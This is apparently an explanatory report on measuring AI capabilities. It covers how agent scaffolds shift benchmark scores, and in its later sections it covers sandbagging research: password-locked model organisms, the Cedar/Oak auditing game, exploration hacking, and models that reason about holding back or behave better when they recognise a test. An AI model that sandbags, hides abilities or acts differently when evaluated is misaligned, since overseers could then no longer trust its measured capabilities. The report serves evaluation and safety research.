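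ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because giving every model the same interface makes comparisons fairer. But an argument that a model lacks a capability should be based on the higher score, which came from the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that this adapter uses documented features that any developer can call. Testers who used only the Standard harness would therefore have underestimated what ordinary customers could do with the model.

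### Studies that disagree

Researchers who have compared scaffolds on other tasks disagree about how much scaffolds matter. Gundlach and colleagues analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on tasks such as programming, web browsing and scientific reasoning. HAL typically runs a model in both a general-purpose scaffold and one built for the benchmark.

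The benchmark and the cost of the run together explained about 52% of the variation in scores. Adding the scaffold as a further predictor improved the prediction more than adding the model did. In the most extreme cases, switching from the general scaffold to a specialised one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost.

One of HAL's benchmarks, CORE-Bench, asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from the original code and data. HAL's team had reported a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5 in its own scaffold, CORE-Agent. Then Nicholas Carlini, a researcher, told the team that the model did far better in Claude Code. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* confirms this and gives results for three other models:

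| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | almost 10 points lower |

In February 2026, METR found no advantage in running Opus 4.5 in Claude Code rather than ReAct, or GPT-5 in Codex rather than Triframe. It resampled the data many times to see how far the results depended on chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant. METR suspected that Claude Code might need more than its budget of 8 million tokens, but raising the budget to 32 million barely changed the time horizon.

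Two studies of programming agents also found mostly small differences in success rates. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Each model's pass rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and all but the largest difference could easily be due to chance. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

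In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three scaffolds on software-repair tasks, then reran the same combinations unchanged, a control that earlier comparisons lacked. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered 13% of outcomes at the median, the same as rerunning without changes. Some combinations still stood out, with the OpenCode scaffold scoring 8 to 9 points below the others with one model and 14 points above one of them with a different model.

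*MedicalHarness* (2026) found that the choice of model affected results much more than the choice of scaffold. Across 107 medical tasks, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in results, the scaffold for 12%, particular pairings of the two for another 12%, and chance differences between runs for the remaining 18%.

### What could explain the disagreement

The findings conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Gundlach and colleagues compared scores at equal cost, so a scaffold that uses 40 times as many tokens to solve the same tasks does badly in their analysis, even though its pass rate is the same. Their finding is therefore compatible with the small differences in pass rates that Vats and Golev reported. It doesn't show that the scaffold usually matters more than the model in determining whether an agent can do a task at all.

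The size of a gain also depends on the baseline scaffold. Most of the comparisons by Gundlach and colleagues use a single general scaffold as the baseline, in which the model has to write Python code for every action, even to search the internet. They point out that many scaffolds would show far larger gains against a baseline without tools. METR started from two scaffolds that already worked well and used the better one for each model, so Claude Code and Codex had less room to improve on them.

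*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects published scores on a software benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranges from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while Opus 4 and 4.5 together range only from 73.2% to 77.6%. Some recent differences might be small because scaffolds in general have improved. Stronger models may also need less help from them.

However, the evidence for that second explanation is mixed. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted before running his tests that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. GAIA is a set of questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in a scaffold with separate planning, acting and rating roles, the largest gap in the study. The size of that gap is uncertain. The 28-point figure leaves out attempts affected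 by a software fault at the provider, and counting them as failures halves it to 14. ReAct also had a different set of tools, so the gap doesn't come only from how the scaffold organised the work.

The scaffold's effect probably depends heavily on the type of task. In ARC-AGI-3, a model has to learn the rules from its own earlier moves, so losing its reasoning does a lot of harm, whereas in software repair the code stays on the disk and the agent can read it again. The medical results fit this explanation. The effect of the scaffold was 0.18 times that of the model on the MedTool tasks, but 0.64 times on MedMemory. Among the three main models, MedMemory was the only case where the scaffold mattered more than the model.

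Claude Code and Codex are also designed to work with a human user, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more, although no user was present to respond. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once completed its four-step plan, found that the solution was poor, and still submitted it.

Scoring errors can make a scaffold look better or worse than it is. On CORE-Bench, HAL's team found that the automatic grader had marked correct answers wrong in eight tasks and that another task had become impossible. Fixing these problems raised Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code from 78% to 95%. These errors had mattered less when the best agents scored around 20%, because few of them got far enough to give an unexpected but correct answer. METR also had to rescore some runs after its software rejected correct answers that contained spaces or line breaks.

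Testers can also poorly connect a scaffold to a benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. Such a low score is easy to mistake for evidence of a weak scaffold or model.

Developers may train their models inside their own scaffolds, which would give those models an advantage there. HAL's team suggests this as one possible reason for the jump on CORE-Bench. Another is that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, held back stronger ones. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), which tests long office-style workflows in several languages, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, and 69.8% in Codex. GLM-5.1, from another developer, scored almost the same in all four scaffolds. But a Qwen model, also not made by Anthropic, did best in Claude Code too, so Claude Code may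 simply suit these tasks.

In research cited by Liu and Han, models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while models without this extra training varied far less. The effect isn't universal. In Liu and Han's own results, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest tasks in Claude Code, 37 in the minimal mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

Changing the scaffold can also strongly affect a model that nobody has fitted to either scaffold. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether models followed a bank's conduct rules, which depends partly on propensity. It found that one Qwen model handled 93.6% of cases correctly in a scaffold with a reviewer, but 82.1% when it could reach the rules only through a search tool. A DeepSeek model showed no significant difference between scaffolds.

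Small samples also make the effect of a scaffold hard to measure. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), a change of scaffold lowered GPT-4o's success rate from 67% to 40%. With only 15 tasks, that drop amounted to four tasks and was not statistically significant. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of a dozen percentage points only about half the time. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the 36-point gap on CORE-Bench.

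For testers who want to know the most a model can do, Gundlach and colleagues recommend running it in several scaffolds and taking the best result. The highest of several noisy scores is likely to be a little too high, so it makes sense to rerun the best scaffold. Starace points out that trying even one alternative scaffold can reveal that a score is fragile. In Liu and Han's study, the best scaffold changed from model to model, so testers cannot choose one scaffold and reuse it for every new release.

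### Gains measured in training compute

A gain of 10 points on one benchmark may mean much more than a gain of 10 points on another. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. It is how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement.

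To calculate it, researchers measure the performance *p* of a model trained with an amount of computing *C*. They add the improvement, such as a tool or a scaffold, and measure the new performance *p*\*. Then they estimate *C*′, the training compute a model would need to reach *p*\* without the improvement. The result is

CEG = *C*′ / *C*

Toolformer was a small language model with access to a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outperformed the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 had taken 20 times as much compute to train. Because Toolformer did better than GPT-3, they put its compute-equivalent gain on those tests above 20.

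"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining", a 2023 paper, reviewed techniques for improving a model after its initial training, including tools and agent software. It measured each technique's gain as the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. Most of the techniques had a gain of more than 5, and some of more than 20. Any extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Asking a model to think step by step had a gain above 9 on many benchmarks and made it about 10 times as expensive to run. LATS, an early agent scaffold, had a gain above 10 on a programming benchmark but made the model about 80 times as expensive to run.

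These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and did not have high confidence in any individual estimate. A gain of 20 on one benchmark also does not make a model as capable overall as one with 20 times the training compute, because a tool such as a calculator helps with arithmetic, while more training tends to improve performance on a wide range of tasks.

Scaffolds have become much more complex since 2023, but the newer comparisons report percentage points, costs or shares of variation instead of compute-equivalent gains. Gundlach and colleagues provide the closest equivalent, estimating that progress in algorithms makes a given level of performance about ten times cheaper each year. By that measure, a scaffold that cuts the cost a hundredfold is worth roughly two years of progress. However, this compares running costs and does not measure how much extra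 training would have had the same effect.

For many agent tasks, the original calculation may not be possible. It requires estimating *C*′, the amount of training computation a model would need to match the score without the scaffold. A model without tools cannot break into a server, however much computation went into its training, so *C*′ is undefined for that task.

### Software that appears after release

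A released model's success rate can vary with the scaffold it runs in. With enough time and skill, testers could find the best scaffold that exists when they do their work, but they cannot try software that nobody has written yet. A year after testing, people will have written more scaffolds. As long as the old ones still work, the model's highest success rate across all scaffolds can rise or stay the same but cannot fall.

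Claude Opus 5 shows how quickly a score can change while the model stays the same. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a verified July score of 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3, measured at only one reasoning setting because time was short. In August NVIDIA announced that its AVO agent system had brought the model to 100%. Strands Agents, which makes open-source agent software, later claimed 99.95%. Both companies reported their own figures, which are not directly comparable with ARC Prize's verified score. Some of the gain may also have come from methods that testers could have used in July, such as compaction, which was already common.

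Many people can afford to look for ways to make an existing model more capable. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million. The extra training needed for a new technique sometimes costs less than 0.01% of the original training, which would be under $5,000 for a model like GPT-4. A new scaffold may need no training at all, and once someone publishes it, others can use it too.

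New software doesn't always help. Liu and Han cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold, all tested with the same model, in which token use nearly doubled but the score did not rise significantly. Gundlach and colleagues say they lack the data over time to tell how fast scaffolds have improved or how much more they could improve. They think future models may need less elaborate scaffolds, but expect scaffolds to remain at least as important as they are now.

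Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers leave a *safety buffer* by introducing protective measures at a lower level of capability than the one they consider dangerous. It is hard to know how large the buffer should be without a reliable estimate of how much later software will add to the model's capabilities. Retesting a model can reveal such gains only after someone has found them.

### Claims published without the test set-up

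Many published results omit information needed to judge how well the testers drew out the model's abilities. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to examine 18,574 academic papers that tested AI models in fields such as medicine, law and programming. Where the tested model could reason before answering, only 21.2% of the full texts they could check stated whether reasoning was on or off. Only 18.4% gave the date of the test. Yet about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested.

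On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, the median paper used a model 10.45 points below the best one available at the time. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

The 10.45 figure depends heavily on an assumption about dates. For papers that gave no test date, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap was only 3.52 points among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index. Researchers who report their dates may also choose models more carefully, so the true gap for all the papers could well lie between the two figures.

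Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for authors that covers details such as the model version, test date, tools and scaffold. A reader who learns that "AI" failed at medical diagnosis needs to know whether the best available model failed with reasoning and search tools, or a small model failed without either. Gringras and Salahshoor do not claim that the papers' results are wrong, or that a stronger model with better tools would have done better on any particular task.

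News reports can omit which harness produced a score even when testers publish it. After GPT-6 Astra's launch, several reports, including TNW's, compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter harness, while Sol's came from the Standard harness, on which Astra had scored 62.7%. ARC Prize's leaderboard now lists results from both harnesses and labels each one.

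## Capabilities a model has but does not show in tests

A model can score below its ability even with a large token budget and a good scaffold. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing one. A model *exhibits* a capability if it responds well to a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it would do so under some reasonable prompt, one that does not itself supply the ability. Telling a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not.

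### Why a model may score below its ability

The most common reason a model fails to show a capability in tests is weak prompting. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A tester whose prompt included such an introduction would have underestimated these models. A better prompt can reveal the capability without changing the model, as can a better scaffold.

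Trained refusal is easy to spot when the model openly declines, and testers can get round much of it with a helpful-only version. Hidden refusal is more troublesome. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study by AISI with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn that training against refusals may remove only the explicit ones, leaving the model to give poor answers instead of declining. Developers could also accidentally cause hidden underperformance if training meant to delete dangerous knowledge only stops the model from showing it.

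A model may also perform only at a human level when it could do better, because it tends to imitate people. Training on human demonstrations can strengthen this tendency.

Sandbagging differs from these because the underperformance is strategic. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sandbagging that a developer trains or instructs a model to do from sandbagging that arises from the model's own learned objectives. Greenblatt and colleagues compare the first kind to Volkswagen's concealment of its cars' high emissions. For the second kind, Niyigaba and colleagues cite earlier research in which models deliberately underperformed in controlled settings without being explicitly told to.

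Which remedy is likely to work depends on why the model underperforms. In his essay for Redwood Research, Clymer asks whether the underperformance is concentrated on a few tasks. An aversion to harm probably shows up on many tasks, so a developer can train it away by including some dangerous tasks in the helpful-only training. A sandbagging model might underperform only on the few tests that matter most, and general training might never affect its performance on those. To rule this out, testers have to train the model on the dangerous task itself or a very similar one.

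### Eliciting an ability by further training

The testers first collect tasks of the kind they are worried about and split them into a training set and a test set. For each training task, they obtain a demonstration (a worked solution from a person or a stronger model). They *fine-tune* the model, adjusting its internal numbers to make it more likely to produce the demonstrated solutions. Finally, they run it on the test set, which it has not seen, and compare its score with its score before fine-tuning.

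When nobody can supply good demonstrations, testers can use *reinforcement learning*. The model makes its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. This only requires a way to recognise good attempts, but training can't reinforce a solution the model never tries.

Very few examples are often enough to bring out a capability that a model already has. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain why with the question "What is 2 + 2?". Acceptable responses include "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2". Because the model can already add, it needs only a single example to show it which kind of response the tester wants.

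### Telling an elicited ability from a newly taught one

A higher score after training may mean that the model already had the ability or that the training taught it something new. The score before training can be the same in either case. The difference matters for release decisions because someone with little data and computing power could bring out a latent ability, while teaching a new one usually takes more of both.

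Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves 20 of 100 hacking puzzles in a test. Testers fine-tune it on ten worked solutions to other puzzles, and it then solves 55. To estimate how much of the 35-point gain comes from ability the model already had, they give the same training to an older model that also solves 20, and whose test results they have good reason to believe show its full ability. The older model then solves 30. The training therefore normally adds about 10 points, and the other 25 suggest that the first model had an ability it did not show in the test.

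A second control measures the effect of format. The testers train a fresh copy of the new model on the same ten puzzles but shuffle the solutions, so that each puzzle is paired with another's. This copy can learn what an answer should look like but not how to solve the puzzles. If it scores 24, about 4 points probably came from learning to present answers in a form that the scoring software accepts.

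These controls leave one gap. The new model may simply learn faster than the older one, in which case some of the 25 points were new knowledge after all. Donoway and colleagues therefore measure how much information the model had to absorb from the training data. They call it *excess description length* (EDL):

EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − *L*)

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on training example *i* just before it trains on that example, and *L* is its average loss on unseen examples after training. The loss, measured in bits, is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

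Two hypothetical models can only guess on questions with four options, so each starts with a loss of log₂ 4 = 2 bits per question. After training on 1,000 questions, both have a loss of 0.5 bits on new ones. The first model reached that level within ten questions, over which its loss averaged 1.25 bits, and then stayed there. Its EDL is 10 × (1.25 − 0.5), or 7.5 bits. The second improved steadily over all 1,000 questions, also averaging 1.25 bits, so its EDL is 750 bits. The two models have identical scores before and after training, but the second had to learn a hundred times as much, so the first most likely knew the subject already.

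*Bits That Count*, presented at ICML in 2026, reports that real models needed orders of magnitude less information to reach a comparable level of performance when they already had the ability, in some cases only a few bits from a single example. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model had relevant knowledge beforehand.

EDL depends on the training settings, so testers have to keep those fixed when they compare models. Models also learn the format quickly, and this early improvement can look like elicitation, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. They also use random answers as a check. A model can't learn anything general from random answers, so its EDL should be near zero.

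*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, an earlier study, limits how much of the model training can change. Fine-tuning normally adjusts at least many thousands of a model's *parameters*, the numbers that determine its output. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a model with no fine-tuning and one with full fine-tuning. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of the gap. A hundred parameters can hardly store a new skill, so much of the ability must have been in the model already. Some of the improvement from training so few parameters may still come from learning the expected answer format, which models without fine-tuning often don't follow.

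### Hiding an ability on purpose

With a real model, nobody knows how much ability the testers failed to bring out. Greenblatt and colleagues addressed this problem by hiding an ability themselves. They trained a strong model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Researchers call a model built to show a particular fault a *model organism*. The score with the password gives the true ability, so the researchers could measure how much of it they recovered without the password.

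The researchers used passwords to lock models' performance on writing code, mathematics, multiple-choice questions, finding faults in code and a toy task. On the tasks that require long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. Training on one type of problem also unlocked others, including some locked with a different password.

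The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the solutions came from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, the locked model surpassed Llama 7B but stayed below its own true level, however many solutions it saw. Even training on the reference answers left it well below that level at finding faults in code. Reinforcement learning recovered most of its performance as long as it had passable demonstrations to start from. Greenblatt and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works well on current models but may become unreliable once a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people who write the demonstrations.

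Abilities hidden behind a password may be easy to recover, which would make password-locked models an easy test for elicitation. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) added a second type of model organism, "circuit-broken" models, in which training disrupts the model's internal processing unless the password is present. They tried to recover the hidden abilities of both types of model on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge and on programming problems.

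On the multiple-choice questions, many methods worked for the password-locked models, and combining them helped. The circuit-broken models were somewhat harder, but combinations still worked quite well. Programming ability was much harder to recover. Hofstätter and colleagues report that only fine-tuning and training against refusals recovered it in the circuit-broken models. A tester who had tried only prompts would have concluded that these models could not program well. The result also shows that a method's success on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence that it will work on longer tasks.

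### The auditing game

The researchers in these experiments knew which models had a hidden ability, but evaluators of a new model don't know whether it has one, so Taylor and colleagues turned the problem into a game between two teams. The red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, sandbagged by imitating a weaker model unless a password was present. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, and Oak only on hacking challenges. The other three were benign, although two had odd habits that might look suspicious, such as switching languages partway through their reasoning. The blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tasks.

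In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It judged one of the five correctly. It rightly suspected Oak, but it also flagged all three benign models and missed Cedar, writing that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could train the models. Training exposed Cedar, and the team stopped suspecting one of the benign models, but it also stopped suspecting Oak, so it finished with two of the five correct.

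The researchers went on testing after the game, when everyone knew the answers. The table combines the results from both stages.

| Method | Cedar (many tasks) | Oak (hacking only) | Benign models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the model's answers | Nothing suspicious | Some odd failures, not conclusive | Many false alarms |
| Changing the prompt | Smaller gains than some benign models | 8-point gain on hacking | Gains of similar size |
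| Deception probes | Raised on many tasks | No useful signal | Some false alarms |
| Training on one solution to a similar task | Full recovery | Full recovery, but only tried after the game | Gains of about 10 points on some tasks |
| Training on other kinds of task | Large recovery | Almost none | Gains of up to 10 points |
| Training against refusals | None | None | None |

The failure of the first method, reading answers, is perhaps the most worrying because evaluators rely on it so much. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weaker model because it had learned them from one. Reading answers also cast suspicion on benign models. An AI agent that helped with the reading flagged one benign model's score of 49.9% as suspicious because it was almost exactly half. Another benign model was a copy of the small model that the blue team had for comparison, with extra layers that did nothing.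 The team estimated a 95% chance that this copy was sandbagging, partly because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better.

*Deception probes* look for patterns in a model's internal activity that resemble those seen when it makes statements while pretending to be dishonest. In the first phase, they gave a strong and correct warning about Cedar. The blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on the warning because it could not confirm what they were detecting. This was reasonable at the time, given the false alarms on other models.

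Training on one correct solution to a task of the same kind recovered the full ability of both sandbaggers. Oak's results also show how hard it is to distinguish elicited ability from taught ability. The password raised Oak's score on the hacking tasks by 13 points, but training on a single solution raised it by about 35, so more than 20 points came from something other than removing the sandbagging. A tester without the password might have estimated Oak's hidden ability at nearly three times its true size. Subtracting the 10 points that benign models gained on other tasks would still leave an estimate of 25, almost double the true figure.

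Tic-tac-toe was an extreme case because the computer opponent always played the same way, so most models could reach nearly 100% by repeating the moves of one demonstrated game. Such a gain is not evidence of hidden ability. But Cedar's tic-tac-toe score also rose by 41 points, to 100%, after training on an answer to a science question. That answer contained no moves to copy, so the training must have removed some of the sandbagging. The same method failed on Oak, whose sandbagging was so narrow that training on other tasks hardly affected it.

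Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging is easier than proving it. A tester who only wants to know what a model can do may not care whether a gain came from removing sandbagging, overcoming a bad prompt or the training itself, because the higher score is the safer one to use. Someone who wants to know whether the model was deceiving its developer still needs to tell these causes apart, and neither the probes nor the training did that reliably.

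The study covered only ten models, including five simpler ones from a trial game, which is too few to estimate how often a method would succeed. Both sandbaggers in the main game came from the same base model, and the red team had trained the underperformance directly into them. A model that decided for itself to sandbag might have to reason about it, and evaluators could then catch it by reading its reasoning. It might also resist training in ways that Cedar and Oak did not.

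### Other ways to find a hidden ability

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) proposed a way to detect sandbagging without demonstrations, by adding random noise to a model's parameters. Noise normally lowers a model's score, but the score rises if the noise disrupts the sandbagging more than the underlying ability. The paper called this rise a reliable signal across several kinds of sandbagging.

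Taylor and colleagues tried a version of adding noise on Cedar and Oak and found a much weaker effect. They divided each model's best score at any noise level by its score without noise. This ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where it was not. Models that had only been told to underperform roughly doubled their scores. The early results may therefore be due in large part to sandbagging that was easy to disrupt.

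Niyigaba and colleagues compared the internal activity of four models when the prompt asked for correct answers and when it gave them an incentive to answer wrongly. They grouped *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, whose activity tended to vary together. When the models sandbagged, the links within these groups became sparser in all 16 combinations of model and grouping method. The density of links fell by 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points, whereas rewording the honest prompt never changed it by more than 0.24 points.

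Switching off the heads that had lost the most links recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads. It lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the models were answering honestly. This is good evidence that the heads are involved in the suppression. But to find them, the researchers had to compare the model with itself in an honest state. Evaluators who suspect a real model of suppressing its performance don't know which of its answers, if any, are honest, so they would need another way to make that comparison.

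Reinforcement learning now looks less dependable for revealing hidden abilities than it did in 2024. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models that hid their abilities in biology and AI research throughout reinforcement learning, although fine-tuning on ordinary worked examples quickly recovered them. A low score after reinforcement learning alone is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than it might seem.

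### Clymer's conditions for an upper bound

These experiments show that elicitation often recovers a hidden ability. An inability argument requires the stronger claim that the score after elicitation is about as high as the model will reach in the planned use. Clymer describes two ways to support this claim.

The first is to prompt a helpful-only model and argue that it is not sandbagging. The developer can point to evidence that the model is unable to work out a sandbagging strategy, that its scores continue the trend of earlier models, or that it does well on easy problems and badly on hard ones, as expected. When Clymer wrote the essay, he thought that models were not yet capable of targeted sandbagging. That is now harder to maintain, since Taylor and colleagues judge that leading models already have many of the necessary abilities. Cedar also weakens the third kind of evidence, because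 its pattern of scores looked natural, having come from a real weaker model.

The second way is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. The score is then an upper bound if three things are true:

1. If the model underperforms on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
2. The training signal penalises underperformance.
3. Training removes the underperformance that it penalises.

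The first condition can fail because there are few tasks. Clymer imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks who randomly puts five in the training set and five in the test set. If the model sandbags on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test set, so training never addresses the sandbagging. If it sandbags on two, the chance that both are in the test set is 5/10 × 4/9, or about 22%. For three, it is about 8%. The fewer tasks a model sandbags on, the more likely training is to miss all of them. Testers rarely have hundreds of dangerous tasks because such tasks are expensive to build.

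The training tasks may also differ too much from the test. Testers sometimes choose different tasks on purpose, because training on nearly the same task could teach the model the ability they are looking for. The more the tasks differ from the test, the less they teach that ability, but the easier it is for the model to underperform on the test alone. For example, training Oak on reasoning and programming tasks had almost no effect on its hacking score, and the blue team wrongly became less suspicious of it.

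A model that sandbags on only a few tasks, however, has an uneven record that may attract attention. If it sandbags on many, ordinary training is more likely to correct it. Clymer expects this dilemma to protect developers in areas where they know roughly what a model should be able to do. It offers little protection for new kinds of ability, where nobody knows what a normal score would be.

The second condition depends on the people who grade the work or write the demonstrations. If graders can't tell the model's best work from its second best, both get the same grade. If the model could do better than the demonstrations, fine-tuning teaches it to match them, as happened with the solutions from Llama 7B. People can compensate for a while by taking more time, such as a week to check what the model produced in five minutes. But this can fail if the model has an unusual advantage, even if only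 on the task in question, or a good method that no person would think of.

The third condition seems the safest, given how few demonstrations it took to unlock most of the models in these experiments. Ceasing to sandbag is a simple change, and Clymer expects training to produce it quickly, whatever causes the underperformance. He still sees ways the condition could fail. Sandbagging on one task in a thousand lowers a model's training performance so little that the habit may survive. Training might also fail to bring out an ability that it did not directly produce. For example, a model that learned to pick up new skills over days of work might also be able to do so over months, and developers may have no practical way to train for that.

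Developers can check the third condition with experiments like Greenblatt's, in which they build sandbagging models and see whether elicitation predicts what those models can really do. Clymer considers such experiments the strongest evidence available, but researchers can only hide an ability that they already know how to bring out, because otherwise they would have nothing to compare the result with.

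Even where all three conditions hold in principle, the training may not be practical. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that reasons before it answers may perform worse if trained to copy another model's style of reasoning. For open-ended work such as research, there may be no reference solution to train on.

### What test awareness changes

*Test awareness* is a model's recognition that it is in a test rather than in real use. It can affect measurements of both capability and propensity, in different ways and probably to different degrees.

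A test of propensity counts how often the model does something undesirable, such as accessing a file it has no permission to open. If the model behaves better because it recognises the test, the count is too low. This can happen without any plan to deceive, since the model may just have learned that careful behaviour is appropriate in situations that look like the test. Taylor and colleagues report that leading models can behave differently when someone is evaluating them.

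Recognising a test lowers a model's capability score only if the model is also inclined to do worse and able to do so convincingly. Jang and colleagues examined these steps separately in models current in April 2026. Given enough information about their training, the models sometimes reasoned explicitly about holding back to influence the outcome. They did so more often when they had picked up the information from their surroundings than when the instructions had stated it. They mostly lacked the inclination to act on such reasoning, while their ability to reason that way was less of an obstacle.

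This suggests that test awareness has so far distorted measurements of what models tend to do more than measurements of what they can do. METR's search for sandbagging in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which found only false alarms, also supports this, although METR called that evidence weak. Stronger models have been released since both studies, and a model's inclinations can change much faster with further training than its abilities usually do.

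Testers could measure how recognizable tests affect a model's capability score and its measured propensity to misbehave by giving it the same tasks in two versions, one that is obviously a test and one that looks like ordinary use. Suppose the model solves 60% of the tasks in both versions but oversteps its permissions in 1% of the obvious tests and 6% of the realistic ones. The capability score is then sound, but the obvious tests understate the model's propensity to overstep its permissions by a factor of six. If the model instead solved 60% of the obvious tests and 75% of the realistic ones, the obvious tests would understate its capability too.

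It is hard to know which details reveal that a prompt is a test. Oak's password was a small difference in how the prompt laid out the list of tools, and the blue team had no reason to try changing the layout. Building tests from real conversations avoids some of these clues, but testers can't be sure they have removed them all.

If testers suspect that a model is holding back on a capability test, they can train it to do its best and measure again, since the test is meant to measure its best performance. This doesn't work for propensity tests, because training a model to behave well or badly changes the tendency that the testers are trying to measure.

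## Uses and settings the tests did not cover

Larger token budgets, better scaffolds and further training can raise a model's score only on the tasks testers gave it. Testers choose those tasks from a *threat model*, an account of who might use the system to cause serious harm, how they would do it and where they would need help. The assessment therefore misses anything the threat model leaves out.

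A developer usually starts with the broad categories in its safety framework, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. For each category, specialists describe a few plausible routes to serious harm and break them into steps. They pick out the bottlenecks, and testers write tasks on those. This narrows a huge number of imaginable attacks to perhaps a dozen routes, then to a handful of difficult steps, and finally to as many tasks as the testers have time to build.

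Suppose a developer worries about cyberattacks on hospitals. Its specialists think the hardest step is getting from the first infected computer to the rest of the network, so the testers build 30 tasks on that step. The model fails all of them, even with a large budget and extra training. But it is very good at imitating a doctor on the phone and persuading the help desk to reset a password, and an attacker with enough passwords can skip the hardest step. The testers' conclusion that the model can't help attack hospitals is therefore wrong, even though they tested that step thoroughly.

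Testing the listed tasks more thoroughly cannot make up for uses and settings missing from the list. Disclosing what was left out, as METR did for its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, helps only a little because testers can disclose only the omissions they know about.

Even an assessment with the right tasks may leave out the kind of person who will use the model, the live environment it will work in, or the other copies that will run beside it.

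### Users the testers did not have in mind

Specialists write most biology tests, often in technical language. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that people still use the scores to judge how much a model would help a novice. Unlike an expert, a novice may be unable to ask a precise question, spot a wrong answer or ask a sensible follow-up, and then gets less out of the same model.

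Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports average scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments. Leading experts scored 22%, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models on their own 55% to 61%. The novices may have used older models, which would explain part of the gap between their score and the models'. But *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), apparently the study behind the novices' score, also found that models often did better alone than novices did with their help.

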